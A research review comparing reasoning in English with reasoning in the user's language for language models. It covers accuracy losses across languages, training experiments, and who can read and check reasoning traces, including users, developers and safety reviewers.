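QwQ-32B's accuracy changed by less than three points when it reasoned in any of the five higher-resource languages instead of English. With 500 problems and accuracy around 90%, chance can produce differences of one or two points, so most of the true gaps could be zero. The model lost 19.2 points in Telugu and 12.2 in Swahili.

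Model size explains part of the pattern. The average gap was about 27 points for the smallest model, 16 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 5 for QwQ-32B. Qwen3-30B-A3B had an average gap of 11.5 points, mostly because of Swahili. It has almost as many parameters as QwQ but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

The gap also appeared outside mathematics, on a multilingual version of MMLU, a set of exam questions on academic and professional subjects. Averaged over the four models, reasoning in English scored 2.9 points higher for Chinese questions, 5.1 for Spanish, 6.4 for Korean, 6.8 for Japanese and 13.6 for Swahili.

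Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, tested six open models on MGSM and on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the GPQA science benchmark. They used an opening phrase to make the models reason in either English or the language of the question, and ran every test four times. The accuracy advantage of reasoning in English was larger for low-resource languages, and larger on GPQA than on MGSM. Danish, which they count as high-resource, had a smaller gap on GPQA than the five Indian languages they tested. When the models reasoned in English, their GPQA scores varied much less across languages.

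This is better evidence than Qi and colleagues' comparison of AIME with MGSM that the loss of accuracy grows on harder questions, because both reasoning languages were forced. But GPQA differs from school arithmetic in subject as well as difficulty. A model may be able to do arithmetic in Malayalam but have been trained on very little Malayalam text about quantum mechanics. A test with easy and hard questions on the same subject would show whether difficulty or vocabulary matters more.

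### Training on a few hundred examples

Qi and colleagues also tried to remove the loss with SFT. They trained separate copies of the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on 100 or 250 examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The examples were mathematics problems with worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which GPT-4o mini had translated from English. Each copy then had to reason in its training language about questions in all 11 languages. The table shows results with no training, 100 examples and 250 examples.

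| Training language | AIME: traces in that language | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy | MGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 41.5% → 76.4% → 65.0% | 14.6% → 4.9% → 9.0% | 27.4% → 12.1% → 9.3% | 50.7% → 46.4% → 42.9% |
| Thai | 29.1% → 99.6% → 91.9% | 18.6% → 4.6% → 8.0% | 27.5% → 9.1% → 11.6% | 47.9% → 36.7% → 45.5% |
| Telugu | 15.8% → 99.6% → 100.0% | 24.3% → 0.2% → 0.8% | 33.5% → 3.0% → 1.6% | 31.7% → 5.5% → 7.8% |

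A hundred examples were enough to change the language of the traces, but accuracy fell sharply. Adding 150 more partly restored accuracy in some cases, though even that recovery is doubtful for Japanese on AIME. On German questions, accuracy rose from 6.7% to 20.5% as the share of Japanese traces fell from 72.8% to 28.3%. On Japanese questions, where the traces stayed in Japanese, accuracy remained at 4.4%. The average improved at least partly because the model stopped reasoning in Japanese on some questions.

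These losses are too large to come only from reasoning in another language. Before training, 94.6% of the model's traces on MGSM were already in Telugu when it was told to use Telugu. Training raised this to 99.6%, while accuracy fell from 31.7% to 5.5%. Hardly any traces changed language, so the training must have lowered accuracy in some other way.

The GPQA scores support the same conclusion. Guessing would give about 25%, but the Telugu copy trained on 250 examples scored 1.6%. Poor reasoning alone should not put a model that far below chance, but failing to give a usable answer would. Qi and colleagues counted an answer only if it appeared in a specified format, and they stopped every response at 16,392 tokens. A model that repeated itself until it hit the limit, or didn't use the format, would score zero on that question. The results are therefore weak evidence about reasoning in Telugu,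 though they are good evidence against this way of training a model.

### Training on a larger scale

Dobler and colleagues tested whether much more training would close the gap. They trained two copies of the same starting model on the same kinds of tasks for 500 steps. One copy received a bonus for English reasoning and the other for reasoning in the language of the prompt. They did not supply the beginning of the trace in training or testing.

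The study covers nine models and 11 training languages, but it compares the two rewards on only five models, mainly because the others rarely met the 2.5% threshold for a native-language reward. The main analysis also leaves out eight of the 50 remaining pairs because one of the two copies failed to use its intended language.

On languages included in training, the English-reasoning copies scored an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model. The average across all non-excluded pairs was 2.8 points. Adding back the eight excluded pairs lowered it to 2.4, as expected, because both copies in those pairs reasoned in the same language.

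The advantage was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese. The difference can be small in the higher-resource languages, as detailed results for the smallest of the Qwen base models show. The table gives the gain over the starting model on tasks not part of training, including MGSM and PolyMath. In each row, the training and test questions are in the same language.

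| Language of questions | Gain with native-language reasoning | Gain with English reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 25.9 | 24.6 |
| French | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| German | 24.1 | 24.9 |
| Russian | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| Japanese | 21.9 | 23.5 |

Both copies improved by more than 20 points in every language, and they never differed by more than 1.6 points. For this model, the extra training mattered far more than the language it reasoned in. On Chinese questions, reasoning in Chinese did slightly better than reasoning in English.

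Some losses are much larger than the averages. On MGSM and the easiest level of PolyMath, English reasoning scored more than ten points higher than reasoning in the user's language for several versions of Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, especially those trained in Spanish, Thai and Swahili. When the same model was trained on all 11 languages at once, the gap was still 6.6 points.

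In a few cases, training a model to reason in the native language left it worse than before. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model lost accuracy on the easier mathematics after training in Swahili, as did the 4-billion-parameter version after training in Bengali. Both improved substantially when rewarded for reasoning in English instead. The smaller model did not lose accuracy after training in Bengali, nor did the larger one after training in Swahili, so the language alone does not predict these losses.

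However, training on questions in another language can lower accuracy even when the model reasons in English. With the English-reasoning reward, Qwen3-4B finished on average 15.7 points below its starting accuracy on the harder PolyMath problems, even when tested in its training language. Across several models, training only on English questions avoided most of this kind of loss, so the main cause seems to be the lack of English questions in training. A researcher who compared only a native-reasoning copy with the original model could easily have blamed the reasoning language for a loss that also occurs with English traces.

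Other comparisons of trained models have found larger accuracy gaps, including 8.7 points for M-Thinker-7B after one round of training and 8.4 for the Llama model trained to keep reasoning in Ukrainian. Dobler and colleagues also cite work by Huang, Ding and others (2026) in which rewarding native-language reasoning reduced accuracy by up to 10 points in Chinese or German, although that experiment combined the reward with prompts that forced the reasoning language. The low average of 2.8 points may partly reflect the tests Dobler and colleagues used, which include many logic and arithmetic puzzles as well as competition mathematics.

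### A Japanese model against its English-reasoning relatives

Jinnai compared CAT-Thinking, his model that reasons in Japanese, with Swallow and Qwen3-8B on mathematics, science and programming tests, several of which were in both English and Japanese. CAT-Thinking was competitive on most of the English tests, even though it reasoned in Japanese. It fell behind on the Japanese versions of GPQA and PolyMath.

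This result is odd if reasoning in Japanese causes the loss, because accuracy on the English questions should then fall too. If anything, it should fall more, since the model has to move between languages. Jinnai suggests the cause is the mix of training tasks, most of which were in English. The model would have had much more practice reasoning in Japanese about English problems than about Japanese ones.

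The comparison has other weaknesses. CAT-Thinking received additional reinforcement learning on mathematics and code that Swallow did not, and this may have made up for accuracy lost by reasoning in Japanese. Some of the training data were published after the tests and may contain the test questions. On Japanese PolyMath, 53% of Swallow's traces and 33% of Qwen3-8B's contained hiragana, so the comparison is not strictly between Japanese and English reasoning. A second copy of Swallow, trained in the same way as CAT-Thinking but rewarded for English traces, would have given a much clearer answer.

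### Whether English itself is better for reasoning

These gaps suggest that most of these models give more correct answers when they reason in English, but they don't establish that English is a better language for reasoning. Training mainly on English could produce the same gaps even if English had no advantage as a language.

The Korean results of Tam and colleagues are hard to explain by properties of the language. On the same problems, reasoning in English scored 28.2 points higher than reasoning in Korean for one distilled model and 0.6 points higher for another. The two models differed in size and in the pretrained model they were built on, one from Meta's Llama family and the other from Alibaba's Qwen. Reasoning in Spanish lowered accuracy by 22.2 points in the model with the 0.6-point Korean gap, but did not lower it in QwQ-32B. The accuracy lost by reasoning in the user's language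 must therefore depend largely on the model.

Unequal training data is the obvious possible explanation for English's advantage, and it affects all five studies. Dobler and colleagues gave both copies the same amount of RLVR, but that equalised only the last stage of training, and the starting models had seen far more English during pretraining. None of these experiments comes close to testing English itself. To do that, a developer would have to pretrain one model mostly on English and another mostly on, say, Spanish, with equally good example traces in each, and then see whether the advantage reversed.

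Dobler and colleagues' 2.5% threshold probably lowers their average accuracy loss, because it excludes the model-language pairs in which native-language reasoning would reduce accuracy the most. Their average therefore applies only to models that already have some ability in the language.

A forced opening may harm the reasoning even if the new language does not, because the model has to continue from words it would not have produced. This concern applies to the experiments by Qi, Tam, Saji and their colleagues. Tam and colleagues compared their opening phrases with a different method, masking tokens of unwanted languages, and found no significant difference on MATH500. This makes it less likely that their particular phrases harmed the reasoning, but interfering with the model's output still could have, since masking also pushes the model away from the words it would otherwise produce. The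 experiments by Dobler and colleagues and by Jinnai avoid this problem because their models had learned to choose the language themselves.

The same reasoning can fit within a token limit in one language and exceed it in another. In the Greek study by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, Greek needed 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English. If a Greek trace uses about as many words as an English one, 4,096 tokens of Greek hold only as much reasoning as about 1,700 tokens of English. Jinnai used a limit of 4,096 tokens for most of his tests, which is tight for competition mathematics in any language. The ratio for Japanese will differ, but the limit could have cut off more of CAT-Thinking's reasoning than of its competitors'.

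Qi and colleagues and Dobler and colleagues allowed roughly 16,000 tokens, and Saji and colleagues allowed 10,000 on MGSM and 30,000 on GPQA. These limits are higher, but models can still reach them on hard problems. In the forced-language results above, three models scored below chance on GPQA, so some of their answers must have been missing or unusable. We can't tell from the scores how often the token limit was responsible.

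The extra tokens add expense and delay for a developer, so a loss of accuracy under a fixed token limit matters in practice and is not just a measurement error. But the loss comes from having less room to reason, so its remedies differ from those for a loss of reasoning ability. The developer can raise the limit or build a vocabulary that divides Greek words into fewer tokens.

Every study used translated questions. Qi and colleagues translated AIME, GPQA, the instructions and the opening sentences with GPT-4o mini. Tam and colleagues translated MATH500 with Google Translate, but people had checked the translations of their exam questions. Saji and colleagues translated GPQA themselves and checked their added MGSM translations by hand. Jinnai used Japanese versions of English test sets. Dobler and colleagues used MGSM and PolyMath, which also consist of translations.

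An error in a translated question affects reasoning in either language, so much of its effect cancels out when the two languages are compared on the same question. Some of the effect may remain, because a machine translation often follows the wording of its English source, which could make it easier for a model to translate the question back into English than to work with it as written. But a model that reasons in English has to translate the question first and can make mistakes in doing so. Saji and colleagues found wrong answers caused by such mistakes.

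**Random variation** matters most when gaps are small. Training and text generation both involve random choices, which a program determines from a starting number called a seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that changing only the seed could shift a score by 7.7 points. That is more than five times the smallest average advantage that Dobler and colleagues found, and they trained each model with only one seed.

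Averaging over many training runs helps a great deal. Suppose the score of each trained copy varies with a standard deviation of 3 points from seed to seed (an assumption for illustration). The difference between two copies then has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2 points. An average over eight languages has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and an average over all 42 pairs in the main analysis about 0.7:

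$$\frac{4.2}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 1.5 \qquad \frac{4.2}{\sqrt{42}} \approx 0.7$$

On these assumptions, a gap of 1.3 points for a single model could well arise by chance, while an overall average gap of 2.8 points would be very unlikely to. A difference between two individual copies, such as the 1.3-point lead for Chinese reasoning in the smallest Qwen model, is very weak evidence of a real effect. Saji and colleagues ran each model four times to reduce the variation from text generation, but repeated tests of one trained model don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

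Most of these problems probably make the loss of accuracy from native-language reasoning look larger than it has to be. Unequal data, forced openings and token limits all put the less common language at a disadvantage. The choice of pairs by Dobler and colleagues has the opposite effect, and random variation can favour either language.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

For high-resource languages, a capable model can often reason in the user's language with little loss of accuracy. Even without special training, QwQ-32B lost less than three points in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Spanish and Japanese. After training, the average loss for languages such as French, German, Chinese and Japanese was also small, and the best Greek-reasoning model was only 0.7 points behind the original, well within the variation from changing the seed. Developers should still allow for a larger loss on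 difficult mathematics, where accuracy fell much further with M-Thinker and in the forced tests on AIME. Small models without training in native-language reasoning can lose 20 points or more, even in Spanish or Japanese.

The evidence that reasoning in the user's language lowers accuracy is much stronger for low-resource languages. For Swahili and Telugu, every model that Tam and colleagues tested lost at least 12 points when forced to reason in the language of the question. Larger-scale training seems to reduce the loss, but reasoning in English remained clearly more accurate for both languages and for Bengali, and some models became worse than they had been before training. More text and better example traces might remove much of the remaining gap, but nobody has yet trained a model on enough Swahili reasoning to test this.

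The trained comparisons also use small models. The largest had 8 billion parameters in the studies by Jinnai and by Dobler and colleagues, and 7 billion in M-Thinker, while the Greek models use about 4 billion for each token. The accuracy loss in high-resource languages might shrink further in larger models, as it generally did in the forced-language tests by Tam and colleagues. Increasing model size looks less promising for low-resource languages, since QwQ-32B still lost 19.2 points in Telugu but almost nothing in Korean.

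## Whose readability the rewards serve

Reasoning in the user's language usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and developers hope to get a more readable trace in return. They rarely say who should be able to read it. A trace in Telugu is readable to a Telugu speaker but not to someone who knows only English. Its usefulness also depends on the reader's purpose. A long trace full of false starts may help an engineer find a bug, but it is little use to someone with two minutes to decide whether to trust an answer.

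Readability is how likely a particular reader is to achieve a particular purpose with a particular text. At least five kinds of reader use reasoning traces.

| Reader | Purpose | What probably helps |
|---|---|---|
| User | decide whether to rely on the answer | a language they read well, few and clear steps |
| Developer | find out where the model went wrong | the full, unedited trace in a language the team shares |
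| Safety reviewer | notice deception or harmful plans | the full, unedited trace, including parts that look irrelevant |
| Rater whose preferences shape training | say which response is better | text that reads well quickly |
| Another model | grade the trace, continue it or learn from it | the languages and styles it was trained on most |

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on several kinds of reasoning traces. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, but human readers rated those traces the hardest to follow.

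Models also seem to make better use of reasoning traces in English. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a 14-billion-parameter distilled model traces that it had written in Swahili or Telugu, then the same traces translated into English. The model usually scored higher with the translations. A developer who cares only about how well another model can use a trace therefore has little reason to reward reasoning in Telugu.

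### The argument for the user

The usual case for a language-consistency reward is that it serves the user. According to *MET* (2026), a paper on moral reasoning in several languages, users can audit a model's reasoning "only if it is in a language they understand". In full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The user sees the trace.
2. The user reads the prompt language better than English.
3. A trace that scores well on a language detector is easier for that user to follow.
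4. Following the trace helps the user check the answer.

The statement in *MET* is hard to dispute, but it gives only a necessary condition. A Greek speaker has to be able to read a trace to check it, and the reward benefits her only if reading it is enough for her to check it.

### Hidden traces and bilingual users

Many users never see the trace because the company shows them only a summary. Bhambri and colleagues point out that even OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models produce a summary for people to read instead of the trace. When the trace is hidden, a language reward helps only the company's staff and reviewers, who may well prefer English. The readability argument for these rewards is stronger for open models that people run with the trace on screen.

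The prompt language is also an imperfect guide to which language someone reads best. A bilingual person may ask in Hindi out of habit but read technical English more easily. Still, a human evaluation in *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a trace in one's own language is useful even to people who can read English. The mR3 models grade other models' responses and write a trace explaining each grade. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated traces in English and in their own language from 1 to 3 for factual correctness and logical coherence. The table shows some of the results for one model.

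| Language | Trace in that language: factual, logical | Trace in English: factual, logical |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.9, 2.8 | 2.4, 2.3 |
| Albanian | 2.9, 2.8 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Hindi | 2.9, 2.9 | 2.7, 2.8 |
| Telugu | 2.5, 2.4 | 2.5, 2.4 |
| Japanese | 2.7, 2.6 | 2.8, 2.9 |
| Javanese | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.7, 2.7 |

When the two scores are averaged, native-language traces did better in five of the 12 languages, English traces did better in two, and the two tied in five. The study had 20 raters across the 12 languages, and each rated 15 traces per condition, so most of these gaps could be due to chance. The language of the model's instructions also changed with the language of the trace, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the trace. Still, several raters who could read both languages said they preferred their own, and some found those traces more fluent or more detailed.

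### Passing the detector and being easy to follow

A trace can be entirely in the right language and contain no reasoning. In an example from Anugraha and colleagues, Qwen3-14B received a Telugu arithmetic problem about how many video games a boy has. It wrote many paragraphs in Telugu about how carefully it would answer but never worked on the problem. A language detector would give this trace a perfect score. The raters' averages barely reflected such failures. Qwen3's Telugu traces scored 2.5 and 2.6, slightly above the traces of the model trained to reason in Telugu. Quality ratings may be little better than a detector at measuring whether a trace is useful.

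Traces are hard to follow mostly for reasons other than their language. Bhambri and colleagues showed English traces to groups of 25 people, with each person seeing only one kind. Readers rated whether they understood the reasoning on a five-point scale, giving raw DeepSeek-R1 traces 3.46 and short summaries of them 4.55. They also found the raw traces much more mentally demanding than the summaries (4.65 versus 2.87).

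Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how people diagnose errors in reasoning traces, described long traces as repetitive and badly structured. They had particular trouble connecting premises to conclusions when a trace corrected itself or branched. Better presentation can help. *ReTrace* (Felder, 2025) found in a controlled study that people understood traces more accurately, and with less perceived effort, from interactive visualisations than from raw text.

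Training tends to favour exactly the features that these readers disliked. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos chose a style of Greek trace for their corpus, they scored candidates with this formula:

$$S = 0.40\,b + 0.25\,v + 0.25\,p + 0.10\,\ell$$

Here $b$ measures signs of backtracking, $v$ signs of verification, $p$ the share of flowing prose rather than numbered lists, and $\ell$ length. These features make a trace useful for training, but a Greek reader who wants to check an answer might prefer the numbered list. A language-consistency reward cannot resolve this conflict because it scores a rambling Greek trace the same as a clear one.

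### Following a trace and checking the answer

Even a reader who follows every sentence may misunderstand how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with 80 people who had degrees and spoke English as their first language. The participants saw reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model solving simple arithmetic problems in English. To find what caused a given sentence in a trace, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the given sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause. Participants had to pick the one cause from four earlier sentences. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

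In one problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", though most people would probably choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance.

The result is strong evidence that reading a trace fluently doesn't reveal which sentences influenced which, but weaker evidence that traces are useless for checking answers. The problem itself states the 60-metre distance, so deleting the sentence that repeats it leaves the model with the same information. Deleting the "step by step" sentence changed what the model wrote next, but not necessarily how it would do the sum. A reader could fail this test and still notice that the model had multiplied wrongly.

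Reading a trace helps with checking an answer if a mistake in the trace is likely to carry over into the answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this in 11 languages on MGSM, using traces they had forced into the prompt language. They changed a number in the last sentence of the trace, asked the model for its final answer, and counted how often that answer matched the planted error. The table shows some of their results.

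| Model | English | German | Chinese | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 7B (Qwen) | 56% | 57% | 71% | 53% | 51% |
| Distilled R1 14B (Qwen) | 26% | 50% | 54% | 59% | 28% |
| Distilled R1 32B (Qwen) | 12% | 43% | 59% | 60% | 40% |
| Distilled R1 70B (Llama) | 24% | 26% | 7% | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 4% | 20% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely on their traces more in languages other than English. That fits the 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models well, but not the 7-billion-parameter one, where English falls in the middle. The 70-billion-parameter model also contradicts it in Chinese, where it copied planted errors less often than in English.

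Where the pattern holds, it gives some support to native-language traces, because a German reader who finds a wrong number in the last line has probably found an error that affects the answer. But a high copying rate also means that the model copies a wrong number without checking it against earlier steps. A model with a low rate may still depend on its trace. Qwen3-32B hardly ever copied the planted number in English, yet its accuracy fell by 76 points when the researchers deleted the last third of the trace. It seems to need the trace but to be hard to mislead with one altered number, though Zhao and colleagues suspect that it may have seen these problems in training.

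When the researchers removed the last third of the 32-billion-parameter distilled model's forced Telugu traces, accuracy rose by 22 points, more than doubling. A Telugu speaker who read those traces to the end would often have seen the model abandon a usable line of reasoning.

A trace in the user's language might also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), bilingual participants saw answers to trivia questions, half in English and half in German, French or Japanese. They relied on confidently worded answers between 54.5% and 78.9% of the time, depending on the language. The participants saw short answers rather than traces, but the result shows that trust can vary with language for reasons unrelated to correctness. If a Greek trace raises a reader's confidence equally in right and wrong answers, it doesn't help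 her tell them apart.

### Three readers with different needs

Suppose a woman in Athens who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a model in Greek whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. If she doesn't read English, she can't check an English trace. A Greek trace lets her catch errors about her own situation, such as the model overlooking the warfarin. She is much less able to spot a false medical claim, such as one about how the two drugs interact. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* checked such claims by searching the web or using their own knowledge, so she would need drug names she can look up, and perhaps a pharmacist.

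Suppose an engineer in Pune who mixes Hindi and English all day asks in Hindi why her program runs out of memory. The most natural trace for her would be Hindi sentences with English terms such as "pointer" and "heap". Programming students in *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier* (2024) found it easier to describe their thoughts in their native languages, but they still relied on English technical terms and found it unnatural to use their own language for those. The students were writing prompts, not reading traces, but the preference probably carries over.

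DeepSeek's reward would favor reasoning that is harder for this engineer to read. Under its formula, a 100-word Hindi trace with 20 English terms scores 0.80, and one that replaces those terms with rare Hindi equivalents scores 1.00, although she would have to translate them back into English to understand it. A measure based on script would count a borrowed word as Hindi if the model spells it in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and as English if it uses Latin letters. Neither measure distinguishes a switch that confuses the reader from one that she would have made herself.

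The third reader is a safety reviewer who reads only English and has to check a Telugu trace for signs that the model considered deceiving the user or cheating on its task. If a reward has trained the model to reason in Telugu so that the user can follow, she needs a translator. If the reward is applied in 50 languages, a safety team has to review traces in all of them.

She cannot just ask the model the same question in English and read that trace instead. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared step-by-step explanations from six recent models in seven languages, keeping only pairs in which both answers were correct. They aligned the steps of each pair and scored how much of the content matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.63.

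Explanations vary somewhat even within one language, so they also had two of the models answer English paraphrases of the questions. In 272 of 337 cases, the two English explanations matched each other better than the original English one matched the ones in other languages. So an English trace is a poor guide to what a Hindi or Arabic user received, though a difference doesn't mean that either explanation is wrong.

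Differences between explanations in two languages could help a reviewer decide what to read. Sun and colleagues ranked pairs of explanations that gave the same answer in different languages by how well their steps matched. The worst-matching quarter contained 44% of the cases in which both answers were wrong, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They caution that this pattern mostly reflects how hard the questions were.

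These readers' interests conflict in style as well as language, so no single reward on one trace can satisfy all three. The patient would like the model to leave out abandoned ideas and get to the point. The reviewer may be looking for those ideas, and any training that tidies traces for the patient could remove them. The engineer wants mixed language, which the patient would find confusing.

### Which humans prefer consistent traces

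DeepSeek justified its language-consistency reward by appealing to human preferences, and *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives some indication of whose preferences these were. Before reinforcement learning, human annotators rewrote sample traces in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces in the same style, and people checked the results. The model also translated mixed-language traces into the language of the question. DeepSeek calls the motivation "primarily product-driven" and argues that mixing languages can make text harder to understand and users less satisfied.

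This is a reasonable judgement about a product, but the comparison of training with and without the reward doesn't test it. DeepSeek measured language consistency and scores in mathematics and coding. It did not report whether readers preferred the consistent traces, understood them better or found more errors in them. Its open-ended tests don't show this either, because the model that judged the answers saw only the final summaries, not the traces.

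Every question in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was in Chinese or English, so its claim about "human preferences" applies at most to people who ask in one of those languages and dislike finding the other in the trace. It doesn't cover a Greek speaker choosing between a Greek trace and an English one, or an engineer for whom mixing languages is normal.

People can also prefer reasoning that is no more useful to them. DeepSeek trained the model to write "I" more often because users tend to find first-person reasoning more engaging, but acknowledged that this style may produce "unwarranted trust". A trace that sticks to one language could have the same effect. A rater's preference for such a trace shows that it is pleasant to read, but not that it helps to catch mistakes.

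Kirouane and Petrocheilos make a different case for reasoning in Greek, one that does not rest on a general preference. The original model often gave the right answer through reasoning that a Greek user could not "read, audit, or correct", so they in effect treat the trace as part of the product. Training left accuracy roughly unchanged, and they regard behaviour such as the reasoning language as the purpose of the training.

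For Greek speakers who see the trace and read little English, this is a much stronger argument than DeepSeek's. But both arguments leave the benefit to readers untested. The Greek study scores models on six dimensions, including accuracy, the Greek share of the trace, and the number of words used, but none measures whether a Greek reader can audit or correct anything.

### Translating or summarising an English trace

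A developer could also let the model reason in English and then produce a version in the user's language. This avoids the loss of accuracy from reasoning in that language and leaves an English original for staff and reviewers.

| What the user sees | Benefit to the user | Position of an English-reading reviewer | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the model wrote in the user's language | no translator between the reader and the trace | needs a translation | weak reasoning behind fluent prose |
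| Translation of an English trace | the whole trace in a familiar language | has the original | translation errors, and misreadings that the translator repairs |
| Summary of an English trace | a short account | has the original, if the company keeps it and grants access | doubts, abandoned attempts, wrong steps |

Translation is the closest substitute for native-language reasoning. Anugraha and colleagues had native speakers rate the traces in their training data, all of which had led to correct results. English traces averaged 2.97 for facts and 2.81 for logic. Traces written directly in the other language averaged 2.87 and 2.72, and translated ones 2.78 and 2.64. These differences are small compared with the variation between languages. One annotator found the translated reasoning deeper and more persuasive, but some translations mixed up whether the model was the assistant or the assistant's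 judge, an error that probably came from the translation step.

Users cannot easily notice such errors. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) tested aids for English speakers who had to judge Spanish translations of English articles without knowing Spanish. The aids included highlighting likely errors and translating the text back into English. A Greek patient reading a translated trace and the London reviewer reading a Telugu trace in English are in the opposite position, because they know the language of the translation but not of the original. The study leaves such readers to future work and notes that translating back would not suit them.

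A good translation can also hide a model's mistakes. In one English trace for the Telugu problem about video games, the model read the name Bobby as "Baby". A translator with access to the question might restore "Bobby", and the Telugu reader would not learn that the model had misread it. Fixing the name is harmless here, but a translator could also correct a misread dose or date that had affected the answer.

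Summaries are easier to read than raw reasoning traces, but they leave more out. Bhambri and colleagues tested summaries limited to under 100 words, each a shortened version of a raw trace. Readers of the summaries agreed more strongly that the reasoning had no major gaps (4.54 out of 5) than readers of the raw traces did (3.33). Nobody saw both, so readers of the summaries could not know what was missing. This suggests that a summary can make reasoning look more complete by omitting parts of it.

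For a user in a hurry, a short summary in her own language is probably more helpful than the English trace or a full translation, ideally with a list of the facts the model relied on. It is the worst of the three for a safety reviewer, who would see only what the summary includes. A company could give reviewers the English trace, give users a summary, and provide a full translation to anyone who asks.

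The main advantage native-language reasoning can still offer over translating an English trace is that the user reads the text that influenced the answer. When Zhao and colleagues planted errors in native-language traces, several models changed their answers. A translation made afterwards doesn't affect the answer. If it corrects a mistake in the English trace, the user reads sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer.

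### A test with readers

None of these studies had readers of different languages use traces to find wrong answers. The raters in *mR3* scored quality, the readers in Bhambri's study reported how well they thought they understood, and Levy's participants read only English. Sun and colleagues say they have not shown that diverging explanations affect verification or safety, and that showing this would require a study with human readers.

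Such a study could recruit speakers of Greek, Hindi and Telugu and measure how well each person reads English. Participants would see questions with answers from a model, about half of them wrong. For each question, a participant would get one of five versions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with an English trace
- the answer with a trace that the model wrote in the participant's language
- the answer with a translation of the English trace
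- the answer with a summary in the participant's language

Readers would accept or reject each answer and mark the first error they found. The researchers would have to count how many correct answers readers rejected, as well as how many wrong ones, because a trace that makes readers suspicious of everything would also lead them to catch more errors. The researchers would also need to test the version with no trace to see whether having any trace helps at all.

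Models make different mistakes in different languages, which complicates the comparison. One part of the study should therefore use the same error in every version, to measure how the language affects the reader. Another should use the errors each version of the model makes, because users will see those errors. The study would need about 385 independent judgements of wrong answers per version to reliably distinguish a 50% detection rate from a 60% one (80% power at the 5% significance level). In practice it would need more, because judgements by the same person are not independent.

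The results would show whether the reward is worth its cost to the user. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right and $d$ the share of wrong answers that the reader catches. The share of all answers that are wrong and that the reader accepts is

$$(1-a)(1-d)$$

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it reasons in English, and a user who cannot read the trace catches none of its mistakes. She then accepts a wrong answer 20% of the time. If reasoning in her language lowers accuracy by 2.8 points, the average drop that Dobler and colleagues found, she accepts fewer wrong answers than before if the trace helps her catch more than about 12% of the model's mistakes. If it lowers accuracy by 19.2 points, as for QwQ-32B in Telugu, she has to catch more than about 49%.

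An attentive reader seems able to reach the first target but unlikely to reach the second, given how much trouble people have with long traces even in English. Accounting for the harm of rejecting right answers would raise both targets.

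## What English reasoning does to meaning, facts and cultural judgement

Reasoning in English and translating for the user afterwards works well only if the English step leaves the content of the answer alone. English is a neutral medium for reasoning if a Hindi speaker gets the same answer from an English trace as from an equally careful Hindi one. That requires four things:

- The meaning of the question survives translation into English.
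- The model can recall the facts it needs as easily in English as in the user's language.
- If the answer is a judgement, it doesn't depend on the language of the reasoning.
- The conclusion survives translation back into the user's language.

Most of the tests described so far use mathematics problems. These require few cultural facts and no moral judgement, and their answers are usually numbers, which need no translation. Reasoning in English can therefore appear neutral on these tests as long as the model understands the question.

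### Understanding the question

Saji and colleagues estimated what share of wrong answers come from mistakes in translation. They took the questions that QwQ-32B got wrong when reasoning in English, gave GPT-4o mini each question and its English trace, told it the answer was wrong, and asked whether the trace had omitted or mistranslated anything in the question. On MGSM, GPT-4o mini flagged an omission or mistranslation for 77% of wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On GPQA, the share ranged from 44% down to 33%.

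These are shares of the wrong answers, not of all answers. If a model gets a share $a$ of the questions right, and a share $s$ of its errors involve a mistranslation, the share of all answers affected is

$$(1-a)\,s$$

Mistranslation can affect a larger proportion of answers on a harder test even when it is involved in a smaller share of the errors. Suppose a model solves 90% of MGSM's 250 problems in a low-resource language. If 77% of its 25 errors involve a mistranslation, that is about 19 problems, or 7.7% of the total. If the same model solves only 60% of GPQA questions and 44% of its errors involve a mistranslation, that is 17.6% of all its answers.

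To check the judge, native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam classified 50 MGSM traces in each language. They agreed with the judge in 77% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.54. This moderate agreement is enough to trust a large difference, such as 77% against 30%, but not the exact figures. The check covered no high-resource languages or GPQA questions.

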